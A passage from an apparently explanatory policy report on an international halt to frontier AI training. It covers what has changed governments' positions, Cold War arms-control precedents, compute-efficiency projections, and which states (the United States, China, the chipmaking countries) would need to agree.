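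The short text helped attract people who agree on little else, but it leaves out most of what a treaty must settle, including how anyone would recognise superintelligence before building it, who would declare a consensus and how governments would deal with a country that refused. The Sanders–Casar bill would turn a similar demand into law. In Britain, ControlAI has lobbied legislators directly, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

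### What has changed governments' positions before

Elections have changed the American position quickly. In December 2024, Kariuki, speaking for Britain, thanked the United States for its international leadership in AI governance (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Two months later, under Trump, the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, as did Britain. A future administration could reverse course just as fast, so China could not count on any American promise lasting.

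Commercial interests also matter. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict EU duties on general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. France now wants global rules, which would also bind Mistral's larger American rivals.

Incidents have also prompted governments to act. The Security Council session, the White House Accord and the US–China channel all came less than three months after the Hugging Face attack. The attack made a theoretical danger concrete, though it was probably not the only cause. All three responses were cautious, and none limits training.

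Cold War history suggests that the next step could take much longer. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and banned most nuclear tests that August. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If limits on AI training came nine years after this year's incident channel, they would take effect in 2035. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, training an equally capable model would by then take about 1/20,000 as much computing. That trend may not last, but governments that want a halt based on compute limits cannot take as long to build trust as the nuclear powers did.

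### Whose agreement a halt would need

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. An agreement between the two would therefore cover most of the hardware. But if the world had 4 million H100s, the remaining tenth could still perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week.

| Government | What it controls | Main obstacle to its agreement |
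|---|---|---|
| United States | Most frontier developers and AI chips | It believes it is winning, and rejects global governance |
| China | The closest rival developers and a growing chip industry | A halt could keep it in second place |
| Taiwan | The factories that make most advanced chips | China claims the island and may object to its taking part |
| Netherlands and Japan | Essential chipmaking machines and materials | Limits on chip production would cost them exports |
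| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips | Memory is one of its most valuable exports |
| Gulf states, India and European countries | Large or planned data centres | They want AI industries of their own |
| Russia | A Security Council veto and nuclear weapons | It wants each country to decide on its own controls |

The United States and China have to agree first, because neither would accept a halt that did not also bind the other. The chipmaking countries would probably follow if both powers asked, since the Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023 under American pressure. They are less likely to act against Washington's wishes, because they depend on the United States for security.

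Countries with large data centres would have to accept inspections, though the threat of losing their chip supply gives them a strong reason to agree. Russia has less AI hardware and matters mainly because its veto could block UN enforcement. A halt could begin without Russia or most of the UN's other members, but not while either the American or Chinese government opposes it.
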